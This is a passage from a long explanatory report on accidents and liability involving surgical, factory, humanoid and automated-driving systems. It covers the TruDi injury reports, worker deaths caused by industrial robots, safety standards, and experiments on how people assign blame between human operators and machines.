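Later tests included failures. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) compared how one version of SRT-H performed on nine more pig tissues and in a simulator. In the simulator, the scissors sometimes missed the duct or grabbed the wrong tube and cut it.

By late 2026, researchers had moved on to live animals. A robot described in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) completed an appendix removal in three of four rabbits, cutting with an electrically heated instrument. In those three, the learned software was in control for only 34, 17 and 15 seconds. In the fourth, a separate program that monitors the robot's joint limits stopped the robot at the handover, before the learned software had moved anything. Bainbridge wanted this kind of automatic protection for failures too fast for a person to catch.

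*Modular magnetic soft robotic catheter enables visualized intervention in the pancreatobiliary tree* (2026) compared automatic and manual control of a thin tube as it entered the ducts of two live pigs. Automatic insertion took 223 seconds on average, and manual insertion took 253. Two animals are enough to show that the method can work, but too few to show that it is safer than manual control.

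Some groups give the robot a smaller role. *Point Cloud Segmentation for Autonomous Clip Positioning in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2026) presents a system, tested on an artificial model of the organs, that finds where gallbladder clips may go and lets the surgeon adjust the position. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a system that controlled the camera view throughout complete operations in living subjects and reduced surgeons' reported workload. A badly aimed camera is annoying and can be dangerous, but the surgeon notices it immediately.

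None of these experiments let a learned system cut a human patient. If hospitals eventually allow that, surgeons will operate less by hand and may lose some of the skill they need to take over.

### The TruDi injury reports

Surgeons already use navigation software with machine learning on patients. Acclarent sells one such system, TruDi, which helps them operate on blocked sinuses, close to the brain and the carotid arteries that supply it. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to TruDi.

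Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, an investigation published in February 2026, counted the reports about TruDi sent to the FDA. In the roughly three years before the change, the agency received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. These reports described injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025, including a patient whose surgeon reportedly punctured the base of their skull. Most of the injuries allegedly involved the system giving surgeons the wrong location for their instruments.

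Two patients who had strokes are suing in Texas. The same surgeon operated on Erin Ralph in June 2022 and Donna Fernihough in May 2023. Ralph alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, and her lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he had no idea he was near the carotid artery. Fernihough alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology, and that the surgeon had warned the company about unresolved problems. Reuters could not verify these claims, partly because a court order keeps the supporting records confidential. The surgeon's lawyer said he could not comment.

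Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed TruDi. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong. It said there was no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI had caused any injury.

Integra is right that a report can prove little. The FDA cautions that reports often lack detail, sometimes describe the same incident twice and can't establish blame on their own. Medtronic, which makes heart monitors, reviewed 16 reports that its AI had missed abnormal rhythms and concluded that the AI had missed only one. Medtronic was checking its own product, but its review shows how much a count can change when someone investigates.

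Reports of problems with TruDi rose from about three a year to about 25, but they can't be used to calculate a rate because nobody has published the number of operations in which surgeons used it. If that number tripled and surgeons became three times as likely to report a problem, that would account for the rise even if the risk to each patient stayed the same. Many incidents may also go unreported.

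It is also unclear whether the machine learning was involved. Acclarent described it as identifying parts of the anatomy and calculating the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. Most of the injury reports concern the displayed position of the instrument, and an error there could have come from an older part of the system. To find out, investigators would need TruDi's logs from the operations and scans showing where the injuries were.

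The reports don't show that AI made TruDi more dangerous, but they justify a proper investigation, because a real fault could also cause a rise that large, with several injuries of the kind a position error would produce.

### Surgeon, hospital and manufacturer

If an injury leads to a lawsuit, the surgeon answers for careless decisions, including the decision to use a machine, and for any careless failure to check it. The hospital has its own duties, because it chooses the equipment and decides which surgeons may use it. The manufacturer answers for defects in the product and for inadequate warnings. More than one of them can be liable for the same injury.

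Even a robot that only copies the surgeon's hand movements can injure a patient through no fault of the surgeon. Relias Media's *Important Lessons for Medical Providers from Case Against Surgical Device Manufacturer* describes a patient who blamed a burn on defective da Vinci scissors. The court dismissed the claim about warnings because that claim relied on the manufacturer's alleged failure to report incidents to the FDA, and federal law governs that reporting. The court let the manufacturing-defect claim and most of the negligence claim proceed.

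American courts apply the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a maker of drugs or medical devices can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors. According to Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025), the doctrine assumes that doctors have the expertise to weigh a product's risks and can best explain them to the patient.

Fred Taylor suffered complications from a prostate operation performed with the da Vinci surgical robot, and his widow sued its maker, Intuitive. The jury found the company not liable. In 2015 an appeals court upheld the verdict, and Judge Melnick wrote in *Josette Taylor, Estate Of Fred E Taylor, Deceased V Intuitive Surgical Inc* that Intuitive had a duty to warn only the surgeon.

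Washington's Supreme Court overruled that decision in 2017 and ordered a new trial. It held that the state's product liability law gives manufacturers a separate duty to warn the purchaser, in this case the hospital. As JD Supra explains, the court reasoned that hospitals need the warnings to decide which surgeons are qualified to use the robot. According to The Robot Report, Intuitive objected that it had given its manual to both the hospital and the surgeon.

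The ruling depends on a Washington statute, so other states need not follow it, but its reasoning is sound. A surgeon who is overconfident about a new robot is a poor choice to pass on its warnings to the hospital. The hospital can require more training or refuse to let the surgeon use the robot.

### When the surgeon can't check the machine

The learned intermediary doctrine fits the decision to use a navigation system about as well as it fits a prescription, because the surgeon reads about the risks, considers the patient and decides. It fits less well once the operation has begun, because a warning that the displayed position may be wrong doesn't help the surgeon tell when it is wrong. Similarly, the Patriot crews could have known that some alarms were false without knowing which ones.

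Surgeons can partly check the system by touching a landmark they recognise with the tip of the instrument and seeing whether the screen shows the tip in the same place. But this tests the system at only one place and one moment, and surgeons cannot safely check an artery behind bone this way.

Consider a hypothetical navigation system that prevents three serious injuries in every 1,000 operations and causes one by showing the wrong position. A surgeon who knows these figures should use the system, and a hospital should buy it. If the manufacturer has disclosed both figures, a patient injured by the system can't blame the surgeon, the hospital or the warning. The patient can only claim that the product was defective, which in many US states requires showing that a safer design was feasible. If the claim fails, the patient gets no compensation for an injury caused by a system that benefited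 other patients. The European Union's revised product liability law explicitly covers software but still requires a defect.

The manufacturer may not know those figures, and doctors can't weigh risks that nobody has measured. Reuters reported that most AI-enabled devices reach the US market without tests on patients, because manufacturers can cite earlier devices that had no AI. Only 19 of the 49 robots that Lee and colleagues found had clinical testing data.

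The doctrine also relies on the doctor to judge the product independently. The surgeon in both TruDi cases had received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent through 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. The payments make him a less convincing intermediary between the company and patients, though they don't show that he did anything wrong, and companies need surgeons' advice to design good tools. If he had already warned Acclarent about problems, as Fernihough claims, a stronger warning from the company might have changed nothing.

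That can make a claim about warnings hard to win. Winston & Strawn's *Product Liability & Mass Torts Digest* reports that in 2022 a federal court asked California's Supreme Court whether patients must prove that a stronger warning would have changed their doctor's decision. In 2024 the California court recognised a new way for patients to prove causation, though its decision doesn't bind courts in Texas.

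The doctrine still makes sense for risks a surgeon can do something about, but a warning is a poor substitute for better design when the surgeon can't detect the error. Lee and colleagues similarly doubt that making the surgeon the final decision-maker will be enough as robots become more autonomous. *The robotic PIANO*, a 2026 review, argues that the uncertainty and failure modes of every automated function should be disclosed, along with who is accountable for supervising it.

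A navigation system could draw a circle around the instrument's tip to show how far off the displayed position might be. If the circle reached an artery, the surgeon would know to stop. But if the software had misaligned the scan without detecting the error, the circle would be wrong too. The manufacturer should bear most of the responsibility for that error, because it can test for such misalignments before anyone operates.

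## Factory robots and humanoids: safety that does not depend on watching

On 18 June 2016, Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old temporary worker, entered an enclosed robot cell at a car-parts factory in Cusseta, Alabama. She and three colleagues were trying to clear a sensor fault when one of the machines restarted and a robotic arm crushed her. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*, workers had entered cells without cutting the power at least five times in the previous 15 minutes. Their supervisors watched and did nothing, and on two other occasions entered cells the same way themselves.

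The employer, Ajin USA, had a written lockout/tagout procedure for this job. Before anyone enters, workers shut off the machine's power, padlock the switch and hang a tag on it. Each person fits their own lock and keeps the key, so the machine can't restart until everyone has come out. Nobody inside has to watch the robot, because it can't move. Unlike a surgeon following a marker on a screen, Elsea should never have had to judge whether the machine was safe.

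### How robots kill workers

Larry Layne, a researcher at NIOSH, the US institute for workplace safety, made the best count of such deaths. For *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023), he searched federal descriptions of fatal accidents for words like "robot" and "driverless", read each match to confirm that a robot was involved, and found 41 deaths. In 34 of them the robot was fixed in place, and in 32 it made contact with the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 people died during maintenance. Where the description specified the task, it was usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting, as it was for Elsea. People do these jobs to get a stopped machine running again.

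Layne thinks 41 is an undercount because some descriptions were too brief to identify a robot. EHS Today reported an earlier NIOSH figure of at least 61 deaths for a slightly shorter period, so the total depends heavily on the method. Neither figure measures the risk per robot. Layne found between seven and nine deaths in each period of about five years, while annual robot installations worldwide rose roughly eightfold. The risk per robot may therefore have fallen, but worldwide installations are weak evidence about American factories.

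Serious injuries are more common. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 accidents in US severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots mainly amputated fingers and fractured heads and torsos, while mobile robots mainly fractured legs and feet. South Korea recorded 369 accidents that injured robot operators between 2009 and 2019, according to *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*.

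A death in 2018 illustrates how little protection watching gives. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* quotes an official summary in which a 63-year-old worker adjusted a sensor and asked the operator to restart three robots to check the repair. The worker watched two full cycles without incident, then stepped in during the third, and a robot came down on the worker's head. This may have been the kind of overtrust the evacuation experiments tested for, though the summary doesn't say why the worker went in.

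On 21 September 2026, someone at a food factory in Goseong, South Korea, restarted a robot while a man in his forties was still within its reach. He died four days later. Police suspect that a colleague who had gone in with him came out first and thought he had come out too, according to Seoul Shinmun's *로봇에 압착된 40대 작업자 끝내 숨져… 식품 제조공장서 점검 중 사고* (2026). 설 (2026), in *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망*, instead reports that the workers were supposed to have left and nobody noticed that he had stayed to tidy products on a pallet. In both accounts, his safety depended on someone else knowing where he was, whereas with a personal padlock he would have held the key himself.

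### Limiting the machine

The main international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025 for the first time since 2011. According to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*, Part 1 is for manufacturers and Part 2 is for integrators, the firms that install robots and build working cells around them. Part 2 grew from 72 pages to 223, according to ANSI, the American standards institute. It grew partly because it now includes rules for robots that work close to people, which used to be in a separate document.

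The oldest safeguard is a fence. An interlock on the gate stops the robot if anyone opens it, and a light curtain can do the same where workers have to pass parts in and out. Engineers call this a protective stop because it happens without anyone pressing a button. It usually leaves the program ready to resume, and the motors may still have power. A robot in this state looks the same as one that can't move, so workers need to isolate the power before they go in.

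Integrators can also limit the robot's force and speed so that contact does little harm. Halving the speed cuts the energy in a collision to a quarter. ANSI reports that the 2025 edition sorts robots into two classes and specifies how to measure the maximum force of those in Class I. The edition also adds cybersecurity requirements, which make sense because an intruder who could change a speed limit over a network could remove the protection.

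A limit on the arm is not enough, because an arm that is harmless when empty could still kill someone if it were holding a knife. According to IDEC, which sells automation equipment, only a complete application can count as "collaborative" under the new edition. The application includes the robot, the tool, the workpiece and the task.

### Working out a protective distance

A robot without a fence can track how far away people are and stop before anyone reaches it. To set the distance at which it must begin to react, an integrator adds up how far the person and the robot will each move before the robot is still:

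*S* = *v*ₚ(*t*ᵣ + *t*ᵦ) + *v*ᵣ*t*ᵣ + ½*v*ᵣ*t*ᵦ + *C*

Here *v*ₚ and *v*ᵣ are the speeds of the person and the robot, *t*ᵣ is the time before the brakes engage, *t*ᵦ is the braking time, and *C* is an allowance for sensor error and the person's reach. The numbers in this example are illustrative:

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The person keeps walking until the robot is still | 1.6 m/s × 0.4 s | 0.64 m |
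| The robot moves before it starts to brake | 1 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
| The robot moves while braking steadily | ½ × 1 m/s × 0.3 s | 0.15 m |
| Sensor error and the person's reach | Fixed allowance | 0.20 m |
| **Protective distance** | | **1.09 m** |

The person's movement accounts for more than half of the total. If the sensors took an extra 0.3 seconds to detect the person, the distance would grow to 1.87 m. Without that delay, running the robot at half speed with the same brakes would cut the distance to about 0.69 m, because the robot would also stop sooner. Someone running at 3 m/s would cover 1.2 m in the original 0.4 seconds and reach the robot before it had stopped.

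The calculation works even if the person is looking at a phone, but only if they approach from outside. The man in Goseong was already beside the robot when it restarted. He needed a lock, or a sensor that covered the inside of the cell and blocked the restart.

### Robots that learn, move and fall over

This method can still work when a robot's behaviour is learned. Engineers can put a separate, simpler controller between the learned software and the motors, which caps the speed and triggers the stop whatever commands the software sends. The joint-limit monitor in the rabbit operations was a safeguard of this kind. Risk assessment is harder, because an integrator can list the hazards of a robot that welds the same joint all day but cannot list everything a general-purpose robot might pick up and carry past someone.

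Koetsier (2026) points out in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that a good demonstration doesn't prove a robot is safe, because it takes place under favourable conditions and is weak evidence of how the robot will behave in rare situations. Koetsier also cites Erikk Cass, from the AI data company iMerit, who thinks companies should show how their robots learn from each failure. On this view, a robot that has to rely on collision avoidance has already gone wrong earlier. Cass is probably right about that, but factory safety assumes that something will go wrong earlier. It also has the advantage that an inspector can measure a stopping distance.

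A mobile robot's danger zone moves with it. Its braking distance changes with the load and the floor, and people may come round a corner inside the protective distance. Workers can also more easily forget to isolate the robot when there is no gate to open. Layne describes a laser-guided forklift that reactivated and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it.

Stopping a humanoid can be dangerous. Cutting the power makes a bolted-down arm safer, but a robot on two legs needs power to stay upright. If a humanoid 1.7 m tall toppled like a rigid pole, it could hit anyone within 1.7 m of its feet, which is further than the protective distance in the example. Its head would land at √(3*gL*), where *g* is gravitational acceleration and *L* its height, or about 7 m/s. A real humanoid would bend as it fell, so this is only a rough estimate. The robot could kneel before switching off, but that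 requires working balance software, which might be the source of the fault.

### The unfinished humanoid standard

Existing standards leave a gap here. BSI noted that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around, that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance, and that the standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial settings.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap. It covers industrial robots that need active control to balance and that, in the words of the international standards organisation ISO, "could become unstable in the absence of power". In June 2026 it was still a committee draft, open for comments. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a robot component supplier that takes part in the working group. Publication is therefore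 due around the middle of 2028. A separate second part will cover integrating these robots into workplaces.

Manufacturers are building humanoids before new safety standards are ready. Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reported that China made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and that officials expected over 100,000 for the full year. In August the industry ministry proposed at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). On 2 December it announced a week of consultation on plans for nine mandatory standards, including ones on mechanical safety, electrical safety and ethics (周 and 张, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, 2026). The ministry was still asking whether to write these nine, so factories can't use them yet.

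Research has also been uneven. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most were about physical safety, including falls, with less on cybersecurity and standards.

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American humanoid robot company Figure AI, sued the company in November 2025, alleging that it fired him after he warned executives that its robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull" (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired after warning*). He also says that tests on the F.02 model produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult skull, and that a malfunctioning robot gashed a steel refrigerator door (Robotics & Automation News, 2025).

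These are a dismissed employee's allegations, and a very strong robot can still be safe behind a fence. But if the test results are accurate, this robot would hit too hard at the speeds tested for contact with people to be safe. It would have to move more slowly or stay away from them.

### Home robots with a remote driver

The owner of NEO, a humanoid that 1X sells for $20,000, can see the robot but may not be controlling it. If NEO doesn't know how to do a chore, the owner can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it remotely, according to 1X. OODAloop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* noted that 1X had not specified which functions would work at launch without this help.

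The remote worker and the owner each have information the other lacks. The owner can hear a child running down the hall, while the worker knows what the robot is about to do. According to The Robot Report, 1X promises no-go zones for the robot and the ability to blur people's faces. Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO Home Robot as Teleoperation Raises Privacy Questions* reports that remote operators need the owner's approval. These measures mainly protect privacy. A no-go zone also keeps the robot out of the nursery, but it doesn't help if the child walks into the kitchen while the robot is there.

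Remote control makes it harder for owners to judge how much to trust a robot. When NEO loads a dishwasher perfectly, a skilled employee may be controlling it, in which case the owner learns little about what the software can do on its own. Owners therefore need to know who is in control at every moment. China's proposed ethics standard would require humanoids to identify themselves as robots whenever they are switched on, but that would not tell owners when a person is controlling one remotely.

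ISO's draft for balancing robots won't help NEO's owners, because it excludes homes and robots whose travel is entirely under an operator's control. A separate revision of ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, covers personal use and had reached the approval stage by June 2026, according to ISO. If a remote worker knocks over the child, 1X looks more responsible than the owner, since it employs the worker and built the robot. That would change if the owner had told the worker that the room was empty.

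### Employer, integrator, manufacturer and worker

Each party controls a different part of the risk. The manufacturer sets how fast and how hard the robot can move, and the integrator decides where people can reach it. The employer has to make sure workers isolate the power. Workers have to follow the procedure and report faults, though they usually have the least say over how long a repair may take.

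Elsea's employer, Ajin, pleaded guilty to a wilful violation of the lockout rules and was sentenced on 9 November 2020, according to *Auto Parts Manufacturer Agrees to Implement Aggressive Safety and Health Policies* (2020) from OSHA, the workplace-safety regulator. The court fined the company the maximum $500,000, ordered it to pay $1 million to her estate, and put it on probation for three years under an outside auditor. In February 2023 a judge also upheld most of OSHA's 51 citations and more than $1.3 million in penalties, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Administrative law judge affirms citations; Alabama automotive parts supplier to pay $1.3M* (2023). An OSHA official said that Ajin "took shortcuts to minimize downtime".

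Lockout stops production, so workers who need it several times an hour are likely to start skipping it. Managers can enforce it, though Ajin's did not. An integrator can also reduce the need for it by putting the sensors that often fail where workers can reach them from outside the fence.

Penalties are often far smaller than Ajin's. Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician, died in July 2015 when a robot crushed her head at a trailer-hitch factory in Michigan. OSHA found that the factory had not been using lockout and fined it $7,000, according to Food Manufacturing's *Widower Sues Equipment Manufacturers*. American employers pay for workplace injuries through workers' compensation regardless of fault, and in return families generally can't sue them for negligence. According to FindLaw, the makers and installers of the machinery don't have this protection, so Holbrook's husband sued them.

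Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* shows that the court dismissed one robot maker because none of its machines was involved, and released the parts company Flex-N-Gate because state law blocked the negligence claims against it. The judge also treated software as a product, which would make it easier to sue over a dangerous program. *Software Liability* (2022), a commentary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, warned that the decision might be an outlier. Bloomberg Law's *Man Whose Wife Was Killed by Factory Robot Settles Mid Trial* reported that Prodomax, the integrator, settled confidentially midway through the trial. As a result, no jury decided how much of the fault was Prodomax's.

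An employer can also be guilty when someone else's mistake contributed to a worker's death. Michael Sherry, a technician at the New Zealand robotics company Scott Technology, was troubleshooting a meat-processing machine in April 2025 when a carriage moving at about 30 cm per second fatally crushed him. Scott Technology did not know that a contractor had installed a wrongly configured valve, which investigators called a major factor. The company still pleaded guilty and is due to be sentenced in January, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Scott Technology admits failings over Dunedin dad's death in meat processing machine* (2026). Investigators said it could have moved the electrical cabinet so that nobody had to work in the crush zone.

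The parties in a pending Michigan case blame each other. Ronald Adams died in April 2025 when a robotic arm pinned him to a conveyor at a factory owned by the carmaker Stellantis. His family alleges that someone bypassed a safety device with a special key, while the machine's supplier blames Stellantis's working procedures, according to Novosti's *ROBOT UBIO RADNIKA*, citing the Detroit News. The family's lawyer says there is no evidence that Adams used the key himself. Two days before Adams died, a worker reported that the robotic system had moved while in test mode.

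Workers can face legal consequences too. In Goseong, police are investigating the colleague as well as the business owner. If the colleague restarted the robot without checking, he may be partly to blame. But if the company let him restart it without a lock or a headcount, it made the other man's life depend on his remembering to check.

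## Whom people blame, and whom they have reason to blame

Police in Goseong are investigating the business owner as well as the colleague who may have restarted the robot. After many accidents, though, people look first at the person nearest the machine. Some researchers think this leads the public to blame operators for failures they could barely control. Philosophers have worried about nearly the opposite problem, that machines that learn will cause harm for which nobody deserves blame.

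### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that human operators similarly protect the reputation of automated systems by absorbing the blame for accidents over which they had limited control. This can happen without anyone planning it, through how journalists cover an accident and how regulators define a malfunction. Elish was writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, but she thought those perceptions could influence official reports and the law.

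One of her main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and without that reading the autopilot disconnected. The flight computer also stopped preventing manoeuvres that could stall the plane. One of the junior pilots then pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing.

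The stall warning added to the confusion. When the angle between the wings and the oncoming air became extreme, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading became valid and the warning started again. The plane hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze.

French investigators attributed the crash to a combination of factors, including the crew's responses, their training and the feedback they got from the aircraft. American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the tubes. Elish adds that under American certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under those standards,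 a handover that goes badly can therefore be counted only as the pilot's failure.

This point about certification is the strongest part of the case. It is less clear that people blamed the pilots for something beyond their control, since Elish herself writes that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover. Poor training and contradictory alarms reduce the pilots' blame but do not remove it.

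### What would count against the thesis

Elish gives the Therac-25 as an example of a complex system without a moral crumple zone. This radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. When technicians typed a certain series of commands quickly, a software error made the machine deliver a dose while the screen indicated that it had not, so they repeated the dose. Newspapers blamed the computer, and the manufacturer faced lawsuits. Elish suggests that the technicians were not blamed because they could not have known about the fault, the machine had plainly failed to do what its designers intended, and the accidents became public only after months of investigation.

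If these reasons are right, we would expect operators to take most of the blame when an accident becomes news immediately, when they seem to have had a chance to act, and when the machine did roughly what its designers intended. The Tempe crash fits the first condition. Soon after it, the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver, Vasquez. Federal investigators published their first account of the software failures only two months after the crash. But Vasquez had a working brake, and so is a poor example of someone with little control.

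A company's payment to the victims is weak evidence against Elish, because a company can pay while an operator takes the blame. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, but Vasquez was the one convicted. Stronger evidence would be officials mainly pursuing the company after a person made an obvious mistake, as has happened so far in Austin, where a remote assistant gave the wrong answer and regulators have directed their investigations at Waymo. The Patriot shootdown of the Tornado fits neither pattern, since the US authorities disciplined nobody in the crew and no penalty for the manufacturer appears in the public record. In the Benavides case, the jury put two-thirds of the fault on the driver, as Elish would expect, but it also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

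Famous accidents can't show how common the pattern is, partly because Elish chose her examples to illustrate it. They also differ in too many ways at once, whereas experimenters can vary who made the mistake and keep everything else the same.

### When the person and the car both fail

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiments. It is a preprint of research that Nature Human Behaviour published in 2020. The researchers asked Americans online to judge crashes that killed a pedestrian. In the first study, with 786 participants, each car had a main driver and a standby driver whose job was to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either driver could be a person or a machine.

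In one scenario, the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the standby driver failed to step in. Participants rated each driver from 0 to 100 for blame and for having caused the death. The two ratings did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined them:

| Main driver | Standby driver | Rating of the main driver | Rating of the standby driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 73.5 | 74.0 |
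| Human | Machine | 77.7 | 53.5 |
| Machine | Human | 57.2 | 72.7 |
| Machine | Machine | 67.5 | 68.5 |

When a person and a machine shared the driving, the machine got less blame, whether it was the main driver or on standby. A human on standby got about the same rating whether the main driver was a person or a machine. The human therefore absorbed no extra blame, which is not quite what the crumple-zone metaphor suggests. But the machine's rating as main driver fell from 67.5 to 57.2 when its standby driver was human. Participants rated each driver separately, so the machine's blame could fall without anyone else's rising.

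People were willing to blame a machine when it alone made the mistake. When the main driver was on a safe course and the standby driver swerved into the pedestrian, a machine on standby received a blame rating of 83.9 and a human 86.9. In a second study, with 779 participants, a fully autonomous car that failed to swerve received 75.6, and a person who made the same mistake in an ordinary car received 75.7. In a third study, where drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, there was no significant difference in blame between people and machines.

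Awad and colleagues concluded that juries would tend to absolve carmakers when the human and the machine driver had both erred, and that federal safety rules might therefore be needed to hold carmakers accountable where lawsuits would not.

### Drivers with almost no time

Participants in those experiments read nothing about how hard it is to step in. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested whether a driver's ability to respond affects blame. They recruited 250 licensed drivers online and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Each participant read about Robyn, whose car had driven itself without trouble for a long time. The car then met an unfamiliar situation and signalled Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn failed, and the car crashed. In one version, Robyn watched the road throughout. In the others,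 Robyn had been looking for a podcast, reading the news on the car's screen, thinking about dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to take control. They still blamed the driver, Robyn, an estimated 65 points more than the car and 56 points more than its manufacturer on a 100-point scale. They did not blame her less, or the manufacturer more, when she was less able to take control, and they blamed her about as much when her mind wandered as when she read the news.

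The podcast and news cases are weak evidence that people judge drivers unfairly. Someone who chooses to stop watching the road can be to blame for reacting slowly, much as a drunk driver can. The case in which Robyn never looked away is a better test, because Robyn did what the car required and then had to respond at once. Participants blamed Robyn less in this case than in the distracted ones, but the difference in blame between driver and manufacturer did not narrow significantly.

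Many participants explained that Robyn had chosen to use such a car and should have known from the manual what it required. Only a few mentioned the limits of human attention, and they blamed Robyn less. About 80% of those recruited had never or rarely driven a partially automated car, so some may not have known how difficult the job is.

In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery (2021) reported a similar result with people eligible for American juries. Thirty of them each read 16 reports of crashes that happened after a car instructed its driver to take over. The reports varied in how much recent practice the driver had, how difficult the situation was and how much time passed between the handover and the crash. On a scale from 0 (definitely the driver's fault) to 100 (definitely the AI's), the average rating was 12.5. Another 30 people rated the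 driver against the AI's developers, and their average was also 12.5. A third group rated the driver against the company and averaged 15.4.

Avery calls this "fumble bias", but some of it is probably not bias. In some reports the driver had been in control for half an hour or more, so the driver was the natural person to blame. Treating 50 as the neutral answer also assumes that equal fault is the right starting point. Still, every report in the main study averaged below 28, even though some crashes happened soon after the handover.

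Avery then replaced the car scenario with one in which a judge followed an AI's recommendation to set bail at $40,000, when $5,000 would have been more usual. The average was 37.6, compared with 46.8 when a human expert made the same recommendation, so participants put more of the fault on the judge when the adviser was a machine. In a further test with 80 people, explaining why handovers disadvantage whoever takes over raised the average from 38.3 to 49.4. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to instruct jurors, but the explanation made its point so plainly that some participants may have given the answer they thought the researcher wanted. Avery also did not test the explanation on car crashes.

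### Where the machine's share goes

A court cannot find a car at fault, so a juror who blames the car has to assign its share of the fault to someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in cases involving generative AI in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, a November preprint. Each of the 199 participants read two of four cases, such as one in which an AI system deleted a business's data. They divided the fault among the victim, the company providing the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then told all participants that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again.

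Three people who judged a case about a leaked manuscript started with identical answers:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, before | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant A, after | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Participant B, after | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Participant C, after | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A gave the AI's whole share to the company. B scaled up the other shares in proportion, dividing each by 0.85. C reduced the company's share and increased the user's and the victim's. In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, the company ended up with less than its original share plus the AI's, and the victim or user took on more. The figure fell to 27% when the researchers allowed for proportional scaling like B's.

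The study had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing that an AI can't be at fault, so some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency. In two of the four cases, the company in the story did not contribute to the harm, so it was reasonable to move blame to the user. But in a robot accident, the supervisor is often in the user's position. If some jurors answered as C did, supervisors would absorb blame in the way Elish describes. Separate ratings like those of Awad and colleagues could not show this.

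### Why the studies give different shares

If the ratings in the study by Awad and colleagues are converted into shares, a machine with a human on standby gets 44% of the blame (57.2 out of 129.9). Avery's participants put nearly all of the blame on the driver, and most participants in the study by Nguyen and colleagues gave the AI none.

Some of this difference comes from how the question is asked. Separate ratings let people blame both drivers heavily, but on Avery's scale, blaming one more means blaming the other less. When the company is listed as a separate option, people may blame it for the AI's failure.

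The stories also matter, and probably matter more. A machine that drives into a pedestrian has obviously made a mistake. But in the studies by Avery and by Beckers and colleagues, the car detected that it needed help and requested it, which can look like a system working as intended. Participants may have followed the same logic as the standards for autopilots, under which a car that hands over control has done what it should.

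Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment by Franklin and colleagues in which participants blamed automated drivers more than human drivers in every situation tested. This could be compatible with the results for shared control, because comparing a machine in one car with a person in another is a different task from judging two drivers in the same car.

Perceived control seems to matter in some studies and not in others. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), a survey of fire-service staff, cites research in which people held humans less responsible as automation increased, partly because they thought the humans had less control. Robyn's reduced ability did not lead people to hold her less responsible. But Robyn still had a steering wheel, and Beckers and colleagues note that people do shift blame away from drivers who have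 no means of overriding the car. People may find it easier to allow for a missing steering wheel than for a driver having a few seconds too little time.

### From questionnaires to juries

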